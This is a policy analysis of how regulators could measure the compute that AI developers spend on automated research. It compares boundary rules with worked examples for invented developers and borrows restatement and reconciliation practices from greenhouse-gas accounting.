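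Organizations are more stable than models, so the main figure for research should be the organization's total, with research control determining which chip-hours count toward it. Job records can still name the models involved in each experiment, so a regulator could follow one model's work across companies without using the model to calculate the total. Existing laws could keep their training thresholds for regulating models, but a duty to report research compute shouldn't depend on those thresholds alone, because a company can do a great deal of AI research without training a frontier model of its own.

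## A worked calculation for automated research

Research control determines which machines count toward a developer's total, but not what they were used for. The developer therefore needs a second step to sort the compute inside its boundary by purpose.

### Five uses of compute

Most of a developer's compute goes to five uses:

- training the models that it plans to release or to use itself
- serving those models to customers
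- experiments that its staff design and launch
- running AI research agents, which are AI systems that work through a research task in many steps
- experiments that those agents design and launch

Automated research uses compute to run both the agents and the experiments they launch, and the two amounts can be very different. Suppose an agent spends a day designing a test of a new training method, using the equivalent of one H100 for that day, or 24 chip-hours. It then runs the test on 500 H100s for 10 hours, which takes 5,000 chip-hours. A rule that counted only the compute used to run agents would include 24 of the 5,024 chip-hours, less than half a percent.

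The 5,000 chip-hours should count even if the developer's staff might have run the same test anyway, because the figure should show how much research AI systems carry out. It is still worth separating the compute for agents, which gives a rough idea of how much work the AI systems put in, from the compute for experiments, which shows how much hardware they direct.

Many experiments mix human and automated work. A person may set the goal and leave the design to an agent, or design the experiment and have an agent write the code. The calculation below counts an experiment as automated if an agent chose its design and started it, even if a person set the goal or approved the plan. It counts each chip-hour once, even if one agent starts another.

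Some proposed policies would depend on this sorting. IFP, a US think tank, suggests setting thresholds for automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff to serving users and building applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. To tell whether compute had moved, a regulator would need figures for compute use by purpose, with safety research listed separately.

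### The compute-distribution metric

The nearest existing proposal, a metric from Chan and colleagues, measures in floating-point operations how much compute a company uses for each of seven activities: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Mid-training and post-training refine a model after its main training run. Internal inference includes running the coding and research agents that staff use, and external deployment means serving customers.

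A shift toward internal inference could be a sign of automation, especially if internal inference grows faster than external deployment. A company that is simply getting bigger would probably use more compute for both.

Companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, so the main difficulty is labeling it. Chan and colleagues suggest one classifier to tag jobs when staff submit them to a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. Outsiders can estimate the split from a company's spending, but not in much detail.

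The metric can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. A more efficient method lets a company do the same work with less compute, and market conditions or investors' demands can affect how it divides inference between staff and customers. Companies with different workflows may put the same job in different categories.

Chan and colleagues rate the figures as highly sensitive, because they would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. To protect individual companies' figures, a government could collect them in confidence and publish only industry-wide totals. That would work only if every company drew its boundary the same way.

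The seven categories group all experiments together, whether people or AI agents designed them. In the earlier example, the agent's 24 chip-hours would count as internal inference, while the 5,000 chip-hours for its test would be counted with experiments that people designed. A company could therefore hand most of its experiments to agents with only a small change in the metric. Toner and colleagues' proposed comparison of human-designed and AI-designed experiments would separate the two.

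### The capital-share metric

The second metric from Chan and colleagues uses money instead of operations:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D costs, including labor}} \times 100$$

If AI systems take over work from people, spending should move from salaries to compute and the share should rise. Companies already track their research spending for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research could make their figures easier to compare. The share is also less sensitive to disclose than compute distribution because it doesn't expose specific techniques or capabilities.

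Chan and colleagues warn that the capital share can rise for other reasons, such as bigger training runs, more expensive chips or waste. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on other research costs, for a capital share of 75 percent. If the price of compute fell by a third, the share would drop to 67 percent with no change in the research. Using the share together with compute distribution would help show whether a rise came from training or inference.

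The boundary affects this metric too. If an investor supplied half of that compute in exchange for stock and the company recorded no cost for it, the metric would fall from 75 percent to 60. Pricing all compute at the market rate, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, would avoid this drop.

Both metrics record automation only after it has happened, and they may give little warning of a sudden acceleration. If AI systems did nearly everything except set the direction of research, that one human task could limit the pace of the whole process. Automating it might greatly speed up research while barely changing either metric. Companies would collect the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want independent organizations to help check the results.

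### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, mainly measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. These hours don't show how many chips the agents used or how much they got done.

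The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent 300 chip-hours, or 12.5 H100s for a day. The actual number of chips is probably lower, because API prices normally include a margin. This estimate also leaves out the experiments the agents launch, which may use most of the compute.

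OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by task, using Epoch AI's classification of research work. In January, most tokens went to writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of runs had grown notably, while high-level planning was still a tiny part. Tokens are a poor guide to compute here, because an agent may need very few of them to start a job on thousands of chips.

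The compute figures from OpenAI are all relative. After new security restrictions on its Astra model on August 7, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent in a week, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The figures cover reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85 percent of the decline, so the other work must have used about three times as many chips as the Astra-class work beforehand. The total therefore fell by only about 2 percent. A regulator that tracked only the restricted model would have seen a steep fall in compute, although most of the compute taken from Astra-class work had moved to other models.

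Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed on September 17. It covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. The first measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

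Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and put 26 percent of its research and development work at AL4 in August and more than 90 percent at AL3 or above. A rule for compute would also need a level, and the choice between AL3 and AL4 could matter as much as the choice of boundary. AL4 is closer to the test used here, since an agent that works from a general instruction usually chooses the design. People may still intervene often at that level. At OpenAI, staff did so at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

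According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the figure was 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that compute as capabilities work.

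The 12 percent is safety work's share of the compute that automated research used, not automated research's share of all compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the two figures as shares of Anthropic's computing resources, which obscures that they exclude compute for serving customers.

The two percentages do place a rough limit on automated research. Let $a$ be its share of Anthropic's research compute and $s$ the share of the remaining research compute that went to safety. If automated research is included in the overall figure, then

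$$0.06 = 0.12a + s(1 - a)$$

Since $s$ can't be negative, $a$ can't be more than about half. If safety work took 5 percent of the remaining compute, $a$ would be 14 percent, and if it took nearly 6 percent, $a$ would be close to zero. The published figures are consistent with almost any value of $a$ between zero and about half.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure of automation | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 26% of research work at AL4 |
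| Figures on compute | Changes in chips assigned to some training | Safety work's share of research compute |
| Total compute | Not stated in the text | None in the press reports |
| Whose machines count | Not stated in the text | Not explained in the press reports |

OpenAI defines "researcher" as anyone in its research organization, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. This definition covers staff and doesn't determine which machines count. Both companies rent most of their compute, so the omission affects most of what a full figure would cover.

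Outside evaluators may see more than the public does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AP (2026) reports that METR found in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to protect information that could help other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

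### An invented developer

Cedar, a hypothetical developer, gets compute in six ways. The figures are averages over a quarter, in thousands of H100-equivalents, and every chip is in use throughout.

| Arrangement | Compute | Of which automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster that Cedar owns and runs | 100 | 10 |
| Dedicated cluster, leased on the balance sheet and run by its landlord | 400 | 60 |
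| Service contract with an investor | 300 | 200 |
| Venture, 40% owned and not consolidated | 200 | 25 |
| Subsidiary, 60% owned | 50 | 5 |
| Hosted inference on a partner's machines | 150 | 0 |

Cedar uses 150 of the venture's 200, including all 25 for automated research. Its partner uses the other 50 for unrelated work. Cedar decides what runs on about a million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world in May 2026.

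The results depend on some further assumptions:

- The leased cluster counts in full under equity share and financial control, as a finance lease does under the current rules. Operational control means running the machines, so under that approach the cluster belongs to the landlord.
- The service contract is not a lease, and Cedar owns no part of the investor. Cedar supplies the code and chooses the jobs.
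- The other partner controls the venture and runs its machines. Cedar chooses the jobs on the part it uses.
- The subsidiary owns and runs its chips. Cedar consolidates it and can direct its research.
- Hosted inference stays out of the total under every rule.

Under equity share, Cedar counts its percentage of the venture and of the subsidiary. Its total is

$$100 + 400 + 0.4 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 50 = 610$$

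and its automated research is

$$10 + 60 + 0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times 5 = 83$$

Under financial control, Cedar counts all of the subsidiary's compute and none of the venture's, so its total is 100 + 400 + 50 = 550 and its automated research is 10 + 60 + 5 = 75. Under operational control, it counts only the machines that it and its subsidiary run, so the total is 100 + 50 = 150 and automated research is 10 + 5 = 15.

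Research control includes every machine on which Cedar can choose the research jobs. The total is 100 + 400 + 300 + 150 + 50 = 1,000, and automated research is 10 + 60 + 200 + 25 + 5 = 300.

| Rule | Total | Automated research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 610 | 83 | 13.6% |
| Financial control | 550 | 75 | 13.6% |
| Operational control | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Research control | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

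The largest total is nearly seven times the smallest, and the largest figure for automated research is twenty times the smallest. Automated research's share of the total varies less, but a regulator that asked only for that share could still get 10 percent or 30 percent from the same records. Equity share and financial control happen to give the same percentage, even though they count different machines.

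Most of the difference in the share comes from the investor's service contract, which covers two thirds of Cedar's automated research and falls outside the boundary under every rule except research control. Suppose Cedar had run those experiments on the leased cluster and used the investor's machines for an equal amount of customer service and training instead. Under financial control, its total would still be 550, but its automated research would be 275, so it would report a share of 50 percent instead of 13.6 percent for the same research. Under research control, the share would be 30 percent in both cases.

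The type of lease also matters a good deal. If it were an ordinary rental, the current rules would exclude it under both equity share and financial control. Equity share would then give a total of 210, with 23 (11 percent) for automated research. Financial control would give a total of 150, with 15 for automated research, the same as operational control. A company that applied the current finance lease rules literally, however, would report 550 and 75 under operational control as well, even though the landlord runs the cluster.

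The definition of research matters less in this case. If 12 percent of Cedar's automated research were safety work, as at Anthropic, excluding it would lower the figure under research control from 300 to 264, or from 30 to 26.4 percent.

### Leaving out experiments that agents launch

Suppose 60 of the 300 for automated research run Cedar's agents and the other 240 run experiments the agents launch. No company has published this ratio, so the split is only an illustration. The agents run mostly on the owned and leased clusters, while their experiments run mostly on the investor's machines.

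| Arrangement | Running agents | Experiments they launch |
|---|---|---|
| Owned cluster | 10 | 0 |
| Leased cluster | 40 | 20 |
| Investor's service contract | 5 | 195 |
| Venture | 5 | 20 |
| Subsidiary | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 240 |

If Cedar left out the experiments, its share under research control would fall from 30 percent to 6 percent. Equity share would give 8.5 percent, financial control 9.1 percent and operational control 6.7 percent. Research control would go from giving by far the highest share to giving the lowest, because the investor's 300 would still be in the total but only 5 of them would count as automated research.

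A good boundary therefore doesn't make up for a narrow definition of automated research. A regulator that adopted research control and asked only about internal inference would conclude that Cedar did little automated research, even though agents directed nearly a third of its compute.

### Cedar's report by line and purpose

Cedar would report its compute on the lines for owned, borrowed and outside compute. The owned cluster and the subsidiary's chips are owned compute. The leased cluster, the investor's machines and Cedar's part of the venture are borrowed, and its 40 percent stake in the venture makes no difference.

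| Use | Owned | Borrowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 230 | 250 |
| Serving customers | 85 | 265 | 350 |
| Experiments by staff | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Running research agents | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Experiments launched by agents | 5 | 235 | 240 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Cedar does 95 percent of its automated research on borrowed machines. If it had to report only the compute it owns, it would report 15 out of 150.

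Over a 90-day quarter, the 300,000 H100-equivalents used for automated research run for 648 million chip-hours, about 32 million on owned machines and 616 million on borrowed ones. The landlord, the investor and the venture could confirm the total of 850,000 borrowed H100-equivalents from their own records, but not that 285,000 of them were used for automated research.

Cedar reports hosted inference on the line for outside compute, with 150 for serving customers and zero for automated research. It leaves out the 50 that the partner uses in the venture, because the partner chooses those jobs and they neither serve Cedar nor use its models.

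Outside compute still affects the comparison that Chan and colleagues suggest between internal inference and external deployment. If Cedar's agents are its only internal inference, the ratio is 60 to 350, or 17 percent, on the machines Cedar controls, and 60 to 500, or 12 percent, with hosted inference included. If customers moved from the partner's service to Cedar's own, the first ratio would fall even though Cedar's agents were doing just as much research, so a regulator should calculate both.

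## When compute moves across the boundary

A developer's reported compute can rise or fall even though its research has not changed. This can happen when the developer sells a cluster and rents it back, merges with another company, hands experiments to a contractor or switches consolidation approaches. Cedar, the invented developer in the worked calculation, could raise its reported automated research from 15,000 H100-equivalents to 75,000 just by switching from operational to financial control.

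Emissions accounting has the same problem and deals with it by going back and changing the old figures.

### Base years and recalculation

Companies measure progress on emissions against a base year. According to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025), a company must choose a year for which it has verifiable data, explain the choice, and write a policy on when it will recalculate that year's emissions.

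Under the GHG Protocol's 2004 standard, three kinds of events can trigger a recalculation of base-year emissions: structural changes, changes in calculation methods or data, and the discovery of significant errors. Structural changes include mergers, acquisitions, sales of businesses, outsourcing and insourcing (bringing outsourced work back into the company). Ordinary growth doesn't count, so a company that builds a new plant doesn't recalculate.

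Suppose a developer used 100 million chip-hours in its base year, and a company it later buys used 30 million in the same year. After the purchase, the combined company uses 143 million in a year, which is 43 percent more than the developer's original 100 million. If the developer adds the other company's 30 million to the base year, the increase is 10 percent, which is how much the two businesses together grew. If the other company didn't exist in the base year, there is nothing to add, and all its compute counts as growth.

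When a company sells a business, it removes that business's emissions from its base year. Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions* notes that a company must apply its restatement policy to both increases and decreases, so it can't restate only when that makes the trend look better.

A compute rule should require the original figures as well as the restated ones. The restated figures show how fast research grew, but the originals show that one company now directs 43 percent more compute than before, and a regulator may care about that concentration even if no new chips were involved. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #8* (2026) describes a draft that recommends publishing both, at least for years relevant to the company's reporting objectives.

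### How big a change has to be

The 2004 standard sets no minimum size for a change that requires a company to recalculate. It mentions a California registry that used a threshold of 10 percent of base-year emissions. The draft revision recommends a threshold of 5 percent or less of the base-year total in each scope. At the working group's August 2026 meeting, 24 of 35 members supported the 5 percent recommendation, 6 opposed it and 5 abstained, according to GHG Protocol. One member objected that 5 percent of one organization's emissions can be more than another's entire inventory.

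A fixed base year would create a different problem for fast-growing developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI rented about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. A change of 20,000 would be five percent of the first figure but only 1.2 percent of the second. If OpenAI kept 2024 as its base year, it would have to restate for changes that were smaller and smaller relative to its current size. Restating the previous four quarters whenever compute crosses the boundary would probably be more useful than maintaining a distant base year.

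Another member asked whether an acquisition and a sale in the same year should cancel out when a company decides whether the change is significant. The subgroup that drafted the text hadn't considered this. For compute they shouldn't, because a developer could sell a cluster that served customers and buy one of the same size that runs automated research.

### Outsourcing and shifts between scopes

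Suppose a bakery sells its vans and hires a delivery firm. The diesel emissions move from the bakery's scope 1 to its scope 3. Under the 2004 standard, the bakery generally doesn't have to recalculate if it reports the relevant scope 3 emissions, because its report still includes the diesel. If it doesn't report them, it has to recalculate.

The draft would make scope 3 reporting compulsory, so under the old rule outsourcing would rarely trigger a base year recalculation. A company could then show a steep fall in scope 1 by outsourcing, because its base year would stay the same. To prevent this, when a structural change shifts emissions between scopes, the draft has the company make the same shift in its base year.

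The drafters haven't decided whether to require this or only recommend it. In a live poll on August 4, 2026, 19 of 36 members wanted a requirement, 11 wanted a recommendation, 3 opposed the provision and 3 abstained. One member pointed out that recalculation is already required for other structural changes, so only recommending it here could be inconsistent.

One member also objected to recalculation in general, saying it can add significant auditing costs and reporting work, and wanted a clear justification before the group made it compulsory. Another said IFRS guidance tells companies not to restate past emissions because of structural changes. In financial accounts, such a change takes effect on the date it happens, so an investor who divides restated emissions by unrestated revenue is using figures for two different versions of the company.

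The conflict with financial reporting mostly affects ratios. If a company publishes both original and restated figures, investors can compare the original ones with revenue and use the restated ones to track the trend.

The objection that restating past compute takes too much work is weaker when a developer sells a compute cluster and rents it back. The developer ran the jobs and should still have the logs, so it only has to move the old chip-hours to a different line of the report. Outsourced experiments take more work, because the developer has to identify which of its earlier experiments correspond to the ones it later outsourced.

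The August meeting also covered how to make the shift. A company could move the old emissions as it first calculated them, or recalculate them as if the contractor had always done the work. Suppose a developer used 5 million chip-hours for a set of experiments, and a contractor with better software now needs 4 million for the same set. If the developer moves the original figure, the outside compute line falls from 5 million to 4 million, which reflects a real saving. If it recalculates, the line stays at 4 million and doesn't show the saving. Moving the original figure is better for compute, since the developer did use those 5 million chip-hours.

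### When the old data are missing

Companies often can't find the data they need, especially for a business they have just bought. The draft gives them three options, in order of preference:

1. The company should estimate the missing emissions if it can do so reasonably. It starts from a reliable recent inventory and scales it back using something it does know, such as production volumes.
2. If no reasonable estimate is possible and the change would seriously distort the trend, the company may choose a more recent base year.
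3. If the individual change isn't significant, the company may acknowledge it without recalculating.

In August, 22 of 32 members fully supported this order and the other 10 supported it with minor edits. The third option had been the most controversial in the subgroup, and one member warned that it could undermine consistency.

Scaling back from current figures works reasonably well for total compute but badly for automated research. Suppose a developer buys a company whose records show that it used 20 million chip-hours two years ago, but not what they were for. Today, half of its compute goes to automated research. Scaling back would put 10 million chip-hours of automated research in the earlier year, when AI agents may have done almost none. The method assumes that the automated share stayed constant, but changes in that share are the main thing a regulator wants to detect. The developer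 should therefore estimate the earlier total and report the automated research part as unknown, or as a range from zero to a defensible maximum.

Mid-year changes cause a smaller problem. The present standard recommends that companies recalculate for the whole year, but lets them recalculate only the months after the change and complete the rest the following year. GHG Protocol's *CS TWG Subgroup 1 Meeting 12* (2026) records the view that partial-year figures for an acquisition aren't worth the extra burden, although one member thought they might be more intuitive next to financial accounts. Schedulers log compute by the hour, so a developer can split its figures at the date of a sale and doesn't need to choose between these methods.

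### A sale and rent-back

Elm, another invented developer, owns 10,000 H100s that run continuously. It uses 4,000 to serve customers and 6,000 for automated research. At the end of a 90-day quarter, it sells the 6,000 research chips to a cloud company, which takes over running them and rents them back to Elm for nine months. Elm rents another 1,000 chips for automated research.

The table gives Elm's report in millions of chip-hours.

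| Line | First quarter, as first reported | First quarter, restated | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, serving customers | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Owned, automated research | 12.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrowed, automated research | 0 | 12.96 | 15.12 |
| Total | 21.60 | 21.60 | 23.76 |

Elm's automated research grew by 17 percent and its total compute by 10 percent. Restatement shows that the same research program grew and moved to rented machines. Without it, a reader who looked only at the lines for automated research might think Elm had shut down one program and started another.

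Restatement doesn't fix a bad boundary, however. If Elm had to report only the compute it owns, its reported automated research would drop from 12.96 million chip-hours to zero. Restating the first quarter would remove the sold chips from that quarter too, so the new report would show zero for both quarters. The trend would be consistent but useless, and the restated report would be worse than the original because it would no longer show that Elm had done any automated research.

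The sale doesn't change the total of owned and borrowed compute, so the total avoids this problem. Restatement then matters mainly for the separate owned and borrowed lines, and when compute enters or leaves the total, as in a merger or when a contractor starts designing the experiments.

### Evidence from emissions and pollution

One member of the GHG Protocol's working group was concerned that companies lease assets to lower their reported emissions. Research on related behavior suggests that this concern is reasonable, though the research doesn't examine compute or the choice of consolidation approach.

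The closest parallel is *Sustainability or Greenwashing* by Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), a study of polluting industrial plants sold in the United States between 2000 and 2020. They used plant-level data on toxic releases to track pollution before and after each sale. Companies under environmental pressure tended to sell such plants to buyers under less pressure, often their existing supply-chain or joint-venture partners. Pollution did not decline after the sales, but the sellers gained better environmental ratings and lower compliance costs.

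That resembles a sale and rent-back, since the seller may keep buying what the plant makes. But the data cover toxic chemicals, not greenhouse gases. The study also can't establish why a company sold any particular plant, and it may have had ordinary business reasons.

In *Exporting Pollution*, Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021) looked at where nearly 2,000 large public companies emitted carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2015. Companies based in countries with strict environmental policies emitted less at home and more abroad. They also emitted less in total, so the policies seem to have reduced some emissions and moved others abroad. This evidence is further from the compute case, because emissions that move to a company's own foreign plant stay inside its organizational boundary. The companies also supplied the emissions data themselves.

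For the plant-sale result to carry over to AI developers, several things would have to be true:

- A high compute figure would have to cost the developer more, for example through extra regulation, than it gained from impressing investors.
- The figure would have to depend on who owns or runs the machines.
- A buyer would have to be willing to take the machines without facing the same cost. A cloud company might qualify if the rule covered only developers.
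- The developer would have to keep the use of the machines after the sale.

The last condition already holds for ordinary cloud contracts. Compute is also easy to move, so the effect could be larger, but nobody can estimate its size from the studies of emissions or pollution. Developers rent most of their compute for reasons unrelated to reporting, so a high share of rented chips is not evidence of avoidance. A better test would compare similar developers before and after a reporting rule took effect and check whether those just above a threshold started selling clusters.

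### A screening assessment on one page

GHG Protocol's draft recommends that companies compare boundaries in a screening assessment, which would make such moves easier to see. A company lists the entities, operations and assets under its financial control and those under its operational control, uses the result to choose its approach, and publishes the outcome if it departs from the recommended approach. GHG Protocol reports that in the live poll in July 2026, before the follow-up survey, 31 of 38 members supported this, 4 opposed it and 3 abstained.

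GHG Protocol (2026) lists the effort involved as a concern and planned to discuss guidance or a reporting template. The draft wording also doesn't require companies to report quantities. A company could list fifty small offices that fall inside both boundaries and one large plant that falls inside only one, and a reader wouldn't know that the plant caused most of the emissions.

A version for compute needs quantities and a third column for research control. Every developer should have to complete it, whichever approach they use. Elm has also hired a contractor whose AI agents design and run experiments for Elm on the contractor's own machines. Elm's assessment for the second quarter could look like this, in millions of chip-hours.

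| Machines | Compute | Automated research | Financial control | Operational control | Research control | Change since last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 chips Elm owns | 8.64 | 0 | In | In | In | None |
| 6,000 chips sold and rented back | 12.96 | 12.96 | Out | Out | In | Previously owned |
| 1,000 newly rented chips | 2.16 | 2.16 | Out | Out | In | New |
| Contractor's machines | About 1 | About 1 | Out | Out | Out | New |
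| **Compute inside the boundary** | | | 8.64 | 8.64 | 23.76 | |
| **Automated research inside the boundary** | | | 0 | 0 | 15.12 | |

The table treats the rented chips as ordinary rentals under the current emissions rules, run by the cloud company.

A regulator could see from this page that Elm reports no automated research under either emissions test, that the 6,000 chips it sold account for most of the difference, and that the contractor's work is small for now. If the contractor's row grew to 10 million the next quarter while the rented chips went idle, the regulator would know where to ask about the missing research.

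The assessment is much less useful if Elm leaves out a row. Elm fills in the table itself, and readers couldn't tell from the table if Elm had chosen not to list a cluster.

### Matching suppliers' and users' entries

When a developer rents a cluster, the supplier usually knows about it too. If both report, each rental should appear once as capacity supplied and once as capacity used, and a regulator can look for unmatched entries.

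The customer should report both the capacity it received and how much of that capacity it used. The first figure should match the supplier's. If the customer reported only the capacity it used, any rented chips that stood idle would look like a reporting error.

In Elm's case, the cloud company should report supplying 15.12 million chip-hours in the second quarter, assuming it also provides the 1,000 new chips.

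| Supplier reports | Elm reports receiving | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15.12 million | 15.12 million | The entries match |
| 15.12 million | 12.96 million | Elm left out the 1,000 new chips |
| Nothing | 15.12 million | The supplier failed to report, or the law doesn't cover it |
| Nothing | Nothing | The regulator sees no gap |

The last row shows the main weakness of the method, which can't detect a rental that both sides hide or chips that a developer owns but doesn't report. The duty to report should also cover capacity that an investor lends for free.

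Even honest reports won't always match, and resale is one reason. If a cloud company sells capacity to a reseller that sells it on to Elm, the cloud company may not know that Elm exists. The regulator can still follow the chain if the reseller reports too. For each company in the chain,

$$R = U + P + I$$

where $R$ is the capacity it received, $U$ is what it used itself, $P$ is what it passed on and $I$ is what stood idle. A reseller that received 3 million chip-hours and passed on 2.4 million to Elm has to account for the other 600,000. Only the $U$ figures go into the industry total, so the compute counts once however many times it changes hands.

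Shared machines are harder to account for because a cloud company may divide one chip among several customers, or run one model for thousands of them and charge by the token. It then has to estimate each customer's share, and the shares may not add up to the hours the chip ran, because some time goes to starting jobs and moving data. A regulator could require a close match for dedicated clusters and allow a margin of several percent for shared ones if suppliers explain how they divide the hours.

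The entries would also be commercially sensitive, because they would show how much compute each developer rents, from whom, and how fast that amount is growing. Both sides of a contract could send their entries to the regulator in confidence, labeled with a shared contract number, and the regulator could publish only the industry total and the percentage of entries that didn't match. Even a total can reveal a company's figure when there are few suppliers. If only two companies supply a certain type of chip, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

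Small timing differences will be common, for example when a supplier's billing month ends a few days after the quarter does. Those gaps should reverse in the next report. If a gap runs in the same direction for several quarters, the regulator should ask both companies for the contract and the scheduler's logs.
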